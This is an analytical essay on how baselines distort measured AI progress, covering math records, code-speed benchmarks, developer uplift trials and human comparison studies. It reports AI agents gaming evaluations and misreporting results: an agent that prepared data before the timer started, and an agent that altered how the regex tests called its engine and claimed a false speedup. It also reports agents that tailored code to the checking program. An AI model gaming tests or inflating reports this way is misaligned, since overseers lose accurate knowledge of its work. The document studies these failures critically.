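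Some records that AI systems set are fairly easy to match. Gideoni and colleagues matched or beat AlphaEvolve's bounds on four of nine problems with $20 of simple sampling.

Nobody counts failed attempts at a theorem, so researchers need a substitute. The label "open" is a poor substitute because, as Tao (2026) points out, anyone can generate open problems at will, for instance by asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, and most aren't worth attention.

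The time since anyone last made progress is more informative, though a problem can go untouched for years because it is hard or because nobody cares about it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

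OpenAI did report how many problems its model attempted for the October release. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. The 372 included 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list for which language models compare pairs of problems and judge which is more important. The list ranks problems by importance rather than by how much effort has gone into them, but mathematicians are unlikely to have neglected many of them.

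### Famous open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

Mentions are an imperfect measure of effort too. Many papers that mention the Riemann hypothesis prove theorems that assume it is true, rather than trying to prove it. The ranking may also make earlier progress look slower than it was, since a problem solved in the 1990s had less time to collect mentions as an open problem. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems instead and found a smaller but still large increase, from about 3 solutions a year between 2015 and 2025 to 13 in 2026. AI was involved in all 13 and in none of the earlier ones.

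AI results don't seem to include a larger share of counterexamples than human results do, even though AI might have an advantage on problems that a single counterexample settles, because a computer can search through many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372.

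A weak baseline can't explain these gains. Many mathematicians had worked on the famous problems for decades, and an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very unlikely to have been overlooked. But the count depends on the choice of list, so "32 of the top 100" is less certain as a measure of speed than as evidence that AI can solve problems that many people have attempted.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a good example because theorists had competed over it since Strassen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* gives the 2022 record as 2.3728596. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Because this value is exact, no method can have a lower exponent, and nobody can find a better one in an old paper, as may have happened with AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications.

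### Small gains over strong records

One of OpenAI's October results was a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. The standard method takes about n × log n steps, and many computer scientists believed it couldn't be improved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes the new bound as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a signal with a billion points, that saves less than one part in a trillion, before counting any extra overhead. He expects no practical use soon but considers it real progress because the ideas in the proof may lead to other results. OpenAI has since improved the bound.

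Speed records in machine learning allow a more direct comparison between strong and weak baselines. Programmers compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, as fast as possible on one NVIDIA A100 chip. In mid-2026 the company Hiverge held the record, at 1.98 seconds. Evaluators gave the record program to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and asked them to make it faster. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), without internet access.

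Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. The evaluators then took the previous record-holder, a 2.59-second program by Keller Jordan, lengthened its training schedule so that it would reach 94% reliably, and gave it to the models. The models cut this weaker baseline's running time by 22.9% and 23.4%, mostly by shortening the schedule again.

Fable started from Hiverge's program, and the clock it used during the test showed a 22.0% cut in running time. Much of that gain was invalid because, for example, Fable prepared data before the clock started and resubmitted its program to try to get a faster machine. The evaluators removed the invalid gains and ran the corrected program 200 times. It averaged 1.828 seconds, beating the previous record by 7.6%.

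The 7.6% figure is by far the smallest of these, but it is the only one that represents a program faster than any before it. In the evaluators' original timing, Jordan's program took about 3.7 seconds and Hiverge's took 2.16. A 23% cut from 3.7 leaves about 2.8 seconds, so the two older models' programs were much slower than Hiverge's, which already existed. Even a far larger gain over naive code can fall short of the record. If the starting program takes 200 times as long as the record, a 52-fold speedup still leaves it taking almost four times as long.

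Fable's main idea was to train on shrunken images first and switch to full size later. Programmers had long used this trick in speed contests on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but none of the public CIFAR-10 records used it. The evaluators had also chosen the task partly because people had not tried especially hard to beat the record. The result is therefore good evidence that Fable can apply a known idea where others had overlooked it, but weaker evidence of originality.

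Starting from the record also reduces the benefit of memorised solutions. The evaluators considered giving the models a basic network instead, but found that Fable had memorised Hiverge's whole program and the other two models had memorised Jordan's. Fable could have achieved a huge speedup over a basic network by writing out the record from memory, but doing so would give no speedup over the record itself.

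## Starting code and work without AI as the baseline: software engineering

A program that already holds a speed record is unusually hard to improve. Most tests of AI programmers instead start with ordinary working code that nobody has optimized, and report how much faster the AI made it. That baseline is easy to measure but may be very slow. Studies of AI at work use a different baseline, the work the same people would have done without AI, which nobody can measure directly.

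### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

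The figure of 52 is measured against the starting code. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement that code leaves, and that it is not the figure to anchor on. It is also not a real-world training speedup. It does show that Claude can find very large improvements when the code leaves room for them.

Comparing Mythos Preview with a person is more informative than comparing its program with the starting code. Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would make it 4 times as fast in four to eight hours, so the model's program is about 13 times as fast as the researcher's. That supports Anthropic's description of Claude as superhuman at this kind of task, at least against one person with one working day. It doesn't show what a specialist could do in a month, because people may still have ideas left after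 reaching a speedup of 4.

Dividing Mythos Preview's speedup by Opus 4's also cancels the speed of the starting code, and gives a 17-fold improvement in eleven months (52 / 3). But the starting code is also the material the AI works on, so its effect doesn't cancel completely. If Anthropic had used code that could be made at most 6 times faster, and Opus 4 had still managed a speedup of 3, Mythos Preview's program could have been at most twice as fast as Opus 4's. The 17-fold improvement is real for this code, but other code could give a very different figure.

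Anthropic's test also leaves out the best existing program for the task. When evaluators started Claude Fable 5 from the record-holding CIFAR-10 program, its valid gain was 7.6%.

### Slow code and mature code

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) built each of the 12 tasks in *PERFOPT-Bench* around a program that works correctly but is deliberately slow, for example because of poor compiler settings or a wasteful memory layout. They tested seven combinations of a language model and an agent framework, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The geometric mean speedups ranged from 3.1× to 9.9×.

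Gains are far smaller on code that experts have maintained for years. *FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 957 performance problems from 70 open-source Python projects and tested seven combinations of model and framework on 108 of them. Average speedups ranged from 1.03x to 1.10x.

Besides headroom, the models and the scoring also contribute to the difference. The FormulaCode results come from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Cui and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. FormulaCode also averages over about 265 timing tests per task, and a single improvement may not affect many of them. Still, the human experts who had fixed these problems averaged only 1.104 on the same measure, which suggests that large speedups were seldom available.

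A slow baseline can also make results less repeatable. For *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents 20 times on the same tasks. On one task, identical runs with the model Qwen3.8-27B gave speedups from 0.51 to 100, because the agent settled on four different algorithms. On another task, results typically varied by only 8% to 17%. They attribute the smaller variation to that task's PyTorch baseline, which already ran in parallel and so left the agents little to restructure.

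Cui and colleagues ran each combination once per task, so luck may explain some of the differences they found. On a text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a 23.5x speedup in one framework and a 1.04x speedup in another.

### An expert's patch as the baseline

A stricter test compares the agent with a programmer who has already improved the same code. Open-source projects record every patch (a set of changes to the code), so researchers can find one that made a program faster, restore the earlier code and ask an agent to speed it up.

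Every agent tested on FormulaCode sped up the starting code, but by less overall than the experts did. Sehgal and colleagues report each agent's "advantage", its speedup minus the expert's, which ranged from −0.050 to −0.011. The agents did better than the experts on tasks where the expert had run work in parallel or in batches, but much worse where the expert had moved work into faster low-level code.

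The new baseline also changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Terminus 2 framework had the highest average speedup over the starting code, 1.099, but its advantage over the experts was −0.041. The same model in the OpenHands framework had a speedup of 1.054 but came closest to the experts, at −0.011. Sehgal and colleagues explain that large gains on easy tasks raise an agent's average speedup, but experts usually made large gains on those tasks too. The ranking also changed because advantage subtracts the expert's speedup from the agent's. Dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's and taking the geometric mean would have preserved the ranking.

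Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, set a pass mark. An agent succeeds on one of their 102 tasks only if its patch is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. They combine the tests within a task with the harmonic mean, because an agent that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower would have a geometric mean speedup of 10. The harmonic mean is 0.2. In May 2025, Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks but reached the pass mark on fewer than 5%. By April 2026, the best score had risen to 41%, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*

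### How one average understates the agents

In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) divide the agent's speedup by the expert's on each of 498 tasks, so a ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert. Their best system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225 overall, and they conclude that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup on average. Yet the same system beat the starting code on 90% of the tasks and the expert on 43%.

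The score is so low because it is a harmonic mean:

score = (number of tasks) / (sum of 1/ratio over all tasks)

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a task with a ratio of 0.001, the lowest the benchmark allows, adds 1,000. Very low ratios can arise when the expert's patch makes a program hundreds of times faster and the agent's patch fails its tests, because a failed patch counts as no speedup.

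Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum for the eight systems they examined. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up a third of the sum. If the model had matched the expert on that task, with its other results unchanged, its score would have risen from 0.225 to 0.34.

To see how much the penalty mattered, they recalculated the scores with every ratio below 0.5 raised to 0.5. The table shows six of the eight systems.

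| Model | Official score | Score with ratios raised to at least 0.5 | Median ratio to expert | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 8% |

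The median best represents a typical task, and by that measure the best systems had caught up with the experts' patches by early 2026. Penalizing rare failures heavily makes sense for someone who plans to install patches unchecked, but in a comparison of agents with experts, it makes a near tie look like a fourfold deficit or worse for the agents.

### How strong an expert's patch is

An expert's patch is usually a stronger baseline than the starting code, but some patches barely help. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' patches from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. The patches met their benchmark's own standard for a real improvement in every run on 411 of 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, but on only 39 of 102 GSO tasks and 11 of 140 SWE-Perf tasks. The median SWE-Perf patch cut the running time by 0.03%, so an agent could match it without doing anything useful.

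The programmers who wrote these patches weren't trying to make the code as fast as possible either. They could stop once the project accepted the change, and other people had to be able to maintain their code. Ma and colleagues found that agents often took shortcuts that suited the test, such as storing answers for reuse or assuming that the data would always have the same shape. An agent's patch can therefore be faster than the expert's even if the project would reject it.

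Chen and colleagues also pooled ten public submissions and took the best patch for each of the 450 *SWE-fficiency* and GSO tasks with stable expert patches. The best patch matched or beat the expert's on 384 tasks and beat the starting code on 449. Picking the best of ten afterwards favors the agents, since they were compared with only one expert patch. But because nearly every task has a patch that beats the starting code, comparing against that code can no longer show how good the best agents are.

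### A regex engine and a faulty test

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes text to search for, such as any date or email address. A regex engine is the program that does the searching. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu describes leaving an AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to write a regex engine for a month with almost no supervision. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times faster than the Rust language's regex library on rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of regex speed tests.

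The agent's regex engine at first appeared to be 1.4 times faster than the Rust library. The library was a strong baseline, since Luu calls it the fastest general-purpose regex engine in existence, but the test was faulty. The agent had changed how the tests called its engine, which allowed optimizations that the normal procedure rules out. When Luu had the tests run properly, the agent's engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library, so the faulty test had inflated the result by a factor of about 2.1 (1.4 × 1.5).

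The choice of baseline could have misled people even after the repair. The new engine was still about twice as fast as RE2, another regex engine, which implies that the Rust library is about three times as fast as RE2 on these tests. Someone who compared the new engine only with RE2 could have run the test properly and reported a doubling of speed, without showing that the Rust library was faster than both.

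The agent had also fitted its engine to the searches in rebar. On a separate set of tests, the engine was at first ten times slower than the Rust library, excluding cases that took too long to finish. After Luu told the agent that hidden tests would count, the engine was only 2.4 times slower. Further work produced more false gains, including a version that counted the matches for a certain pattern without reading the text. Luu spent only minutes on each check and warns that other errors probably remain, so the ratios are rough.

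Other evaluators have met the same problem. Cui and colleagues discarded several very large speedups because the agents had worked out how the checking program operated and tailored their code to it. The GSO leaderboard now publishes an adjusted score that penalises such tricks. Unintentional timing errors can also make programs look faster than they are. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four benchmarks that timed each program over 30 runs and found that only about 6% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard versions.

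### The same work without AI

Uplift is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is what the same people would have produced without AI on the same work over the same period. Researchers can't observe this baseline, but they can estimate it by forbidding AI on randomly chosen tasks, by looking at what people produced before they had AI, or by asking them to imagine working without it.

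Random assignment is the most reliable of these when people follow it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The completion times for tasks without AI provided an estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken without it.

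The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. A 20% cut would have made them 1.25 times as fast (1 / 0.8), but the measured figure was 0.84 (1 / 1.19), so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

The trial covered experienced developers working on code they knew well, with tools that are now far out of date, so it provides little evidence about the uplift from current models. Its lasting result is that developers who had just worked both with and without AI misjudged the direction of the effect in their self-reports.

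### Why the second trial broke down

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

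Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was that the trial had lost its no-AI baseline. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take 10 hours each without AI and 9 with it, and the other three take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. All ten would take 130 hours without AI and 69 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer withholds the three long tasks from the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 63 with it, and the measured uplift is 1.1.

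Unfinished work may have biased the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if random assignment had ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the average time for work without AI was too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tasks without AI.

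Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the two sets of tasks didn't produce the same work. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the uplift, but that the data are only very weak evidence of the uplift's size.

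The tasks that developers did submit give some support to that view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, though luck probably accounts for part of that. Gains on the withheld tasks could have been much larger, but nobody timed those tasks.

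METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest a material acceleration from recent models. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on interviews and the likely direction of the bias, because the measured effect alone is compatible with no change.

METR has proposed several ways to fix the trial. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive experiment could persuade more people to accept work without AI. Setting the tasks in advance would stop developers from withholding the ones AI helps with most, but those tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the choice between tasks, but it would give the most enthusiastic AI users more reason to refuse to take part.

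### Anthropic's output per engineer

Anthropic uses its own past output as a baseline. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years would give a similar baseline. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

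The timing makes it likely that AI caused most of the increase, but lines of code measure only quantity. AI may write 200 lines where a person would have written 100, and engineers may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Anthropic says that 8 almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

In March 2026, the company also asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The question covered the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude programs nobody would otherwise have written. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate their uplift.

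If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's developers, the uplift would be about 2.7. This correction is only illustrative, because the two groups used very different tools and Anthropic's staff had far more practice with theirs. The staff were also judging their own company's product, which could make their error larger.

For some work, the baseline is that nobody would have done it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour would overstate their value to the company.

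### Kwa's calculation from the code figure

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. His calculation treats research as a mixture of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and meetings. In its simplest form, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function,

research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β)

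where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5 and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. Other output then stays the same, and the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that code can partly substitute for other work. If it can't, researchers will move their time away from coding as it gets faster, because the rest of the job is holding them up. If it substitutes easily, they will do more coding. Kwa tested both cases with a more general formula and got nearly the same answer, because the eightfold increase limits what else can be true:

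| How easily code replaces other work | Implied gain in coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The answer is much more sensitive to β, the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa held fixed for simplicity. If that share was 30%, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Since 8^(1/3) = 2, this version gives an uplift above 2 only if coding took up more than a third of their time. Anthropic could settle this with records of how its staff spent their time.

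Kwa also estimates that the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. His central estimate is about 2.5, which he offers as his own opinion, not METR's.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in output per person by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, for which Kwa's model with low-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase than that. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and AI was probably already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

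His colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to relying so heavily on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is about 2.7 times (8 / 1.5 / 2), and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's assumptions could also make the estimate too low, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

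The speed of AI progress at Anthropic also depends on computing power, so none of these figures measures it directly. The company said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which this pace is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

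## People as the baseline: who they are, how long they get and what they may use

Anyone with the right computer can rerun a software baseline, but repeating a human baseline means recruiting and paying people again. The strength of a human baseline depends on how skilled testers require the people to be, how well those people must know the material, how long they get, what they earn and which tools they may use. It also depends on how many attempts testers collect, whether they report the average person or the best one, and which tasks they include.

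*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that Wei and colleagues documented in their 2025 review of human baselines in AI tests. These faults include small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and results without margins of error. Some of these choices can change a result severalfold, which is why reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) call for details of who the baseliners were and what resources they had.

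### Which people

"Human level" has no fixed meaning because it depends on whom the testers recruit. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory and reasoning. This largely avoids having to choose the average person or the best one as the baseline, because a percentile shows where the system falls among everyone tested.

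Romero and colleagues would go further and rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers use a language model to estimate these shares from the results of smaller groups.

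Both proposals suit general abilities better than specialist work. Far fewer than 1% of adults are radiologists, so an AI system could read X-rays better than 99% of adults and still be worse than every radiologist.

### Doctors without their usual resources

A Microsoft study shows how several choices can weaken the same baseline. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

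The 21 doctors in the study diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The abstract describes the 80% as four times the doctors' average.

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues had good reason for this rule because the cases were online, and a search could have turned up the answer or an AI-written summary. But doctors normally look things up and consult colleagues, and nobody measured how much the rule lowered their scores. With unpublished cases, the doctors could have used their reference works without the risk of finding the answer.

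All the doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, while the cases covered many specialties. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they averaged 36 cases each, at 11.8 minutes per case.

Comparing MAI-DxO with the best doctor instead of the average one would halve the ratio between their scores. MAI-DxO got 80% of cases right, about twice the best doctor's 41%. Some of that doctor's lead over the others was probably luck. If all 21 doctors had been equally good and had each seen 36 cases, chance alone would have put the top score at around 33%.

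The main comparison works against the AI systems because it uses their results on all 304 cases but the doctors' results on only the 56 most recent, on which the AI systems tended to do better. The AI's lead is also so large that a much stronger human baseline might not have eliminated it. Even GPT-4o, an older model, scored 49.3%, more than the best doctor. However, the factor of four applies only to generalists working quickly and without their usual resources.

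Using o3 alone as the baseline shows what Microsoft's panel design added. Without the panel, o3 got 78.6% of cases right and ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it got 79.9% right at about $2,400 per case. The design cut costs by about 70% but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the model itself accounted for nearly all of the accuracy lead over the doctors.

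### Newcomers and maintainers

People who know a piece of code can change it much faster than equally capable people who have never seen it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured this with five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The staff who maintained the code had already fixed these issues, and METR paid outside contractors to fix them again. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

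One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both fixes were ready to use. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's fix still needed changes before METR could accept it.

OpenAI's o1 model averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the first issue. That result could support a claim that o1 can do either 81 minutes or 5 minutes of human work. Across all the issues, the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

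Five issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio. METR's standard tasks also need less background knowledge than these issues did, so the gap between newcomers and insiders is probably smaller there, though it doesn't disappear. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts on those tasks, they found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do a routine network operation.

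In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale objects to the use of tasks with little background. Most programmers work on code they know, the blogger argues, so a forecast of when AI will automate their jobs should compare AI with people who have that knowledge. METR largely accepts this reading of its numbers, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. The contractors are still a fair match for the AI systems in one respect, since both were new to the code.

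### How human times become a time horizon

These contractors' times are the basis of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds to many hours of human work. For most tasks, they took the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. They then ran each AI agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

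probability of success = σ[β × (log h − log t)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the square bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

Human time enters the formula only through the ratio of h to t, so the meaning of a horizon in hours depends on which people were timed. If the baseliners had been five times faster on every task, every agent's horizon would have been a fifth as long, but it would have grown at the same rate.

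Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose five people try a task. Three succeed, after 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the other two are still stuck after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4 hours. But if the two failures count as times longer than 8 hours, the median of all five is 8 hours. Leaving out the failures therefore halves the task's estimated length, so an agent that can do the task gets too little credit.

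In the largest set of tasks, about 286 of 460 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%, so the bias is largest there. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures partly because they would have needed many more attempts to estimate how success depends on time. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or lack of expertise.

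The pay scheme contributed to this. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors, counting failures as they did for AI, it came to about 90 minutes, even though METR would pay for up to 8 hours per task. They give OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure it had already passed the contractors in spring 2025. They consider the human figure artificially low, but the standard method errs the other way because it counts the AI's failures and leaves out the people's.

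The type of average matters less. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted AI success better and human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a later article for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that the arithmetic mean would make the tasks about 25% longer. The same author adds that top engineers, such as AI company staff, would be faster than METR's contractors, so using them as the baseline would shorten the horizons.

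Leaving out failed human attempts makes the AI's horizon too short, while timing newcomers makes it too long as a comparison with experienced staff. Nobody has measured whether these biases cancel out. Human times for the longest tasks are the least certain because most are estimates. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Two hours or thirty-two

The time limit can determine whether AI agents or people score higher. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine learning research problems. With 2 hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

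The same 2024 agents and experts were compared at every time limit, and the agents did better at short limits but fell behind at longer ones. They made quick early progress and then improved little, while the experts continued to benefit from extra time. The figures are out of date because current models are far stronger, but a comparison at a single time limit can still mislead.

Short time limits put people at a particular disadvantage because they need time to get started, whereas a language model reads the instructions in seconds. In the recordings Kwa and colleagues watched, contractors doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

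### A week of tuning against 800 hours

Even when people and AI work on the same problem, they may put in very different amounts of effort. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and that AI agents closed 97%. The problem was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The gap runs from the weak model's score to the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers:

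share of gap closed = (new score − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

According to the original report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of its authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best of these gave the 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. They had the code for the researchers' baselines, could share findings, and could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked.

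Two people working eight hours a day for seven days work 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs were probably much closer. The agents cost about $18,000, including computing, and 112 hours of skilled work at $120 an hour would cost about $13,000, excluding computing. A laboratory deciding how to spend its budget could reasonably compare the two results by cost.

But the researchers and the agents also had different jobs. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts its plot of the agents' progress at the human result, at zero hours, and describes their work as "five further days". The 23% is therefore better understood as the agents' starting point than as the most two people could have achieved with the same freedom and time.

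Unlimited scoring gave the agents another advantage, because they could keep whatever happened to score well on that test. On data that the agents had not used to develop their methods, the best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding result was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method closed 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. The team found no clear improvement when it tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

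The agents found much better methods for the original problem, and one of those methods also worked on new data. The jump from 23% to 97% doesn't show how much better the agents were than the researchers, because the two groups also differed in hours, freedom and feedback.

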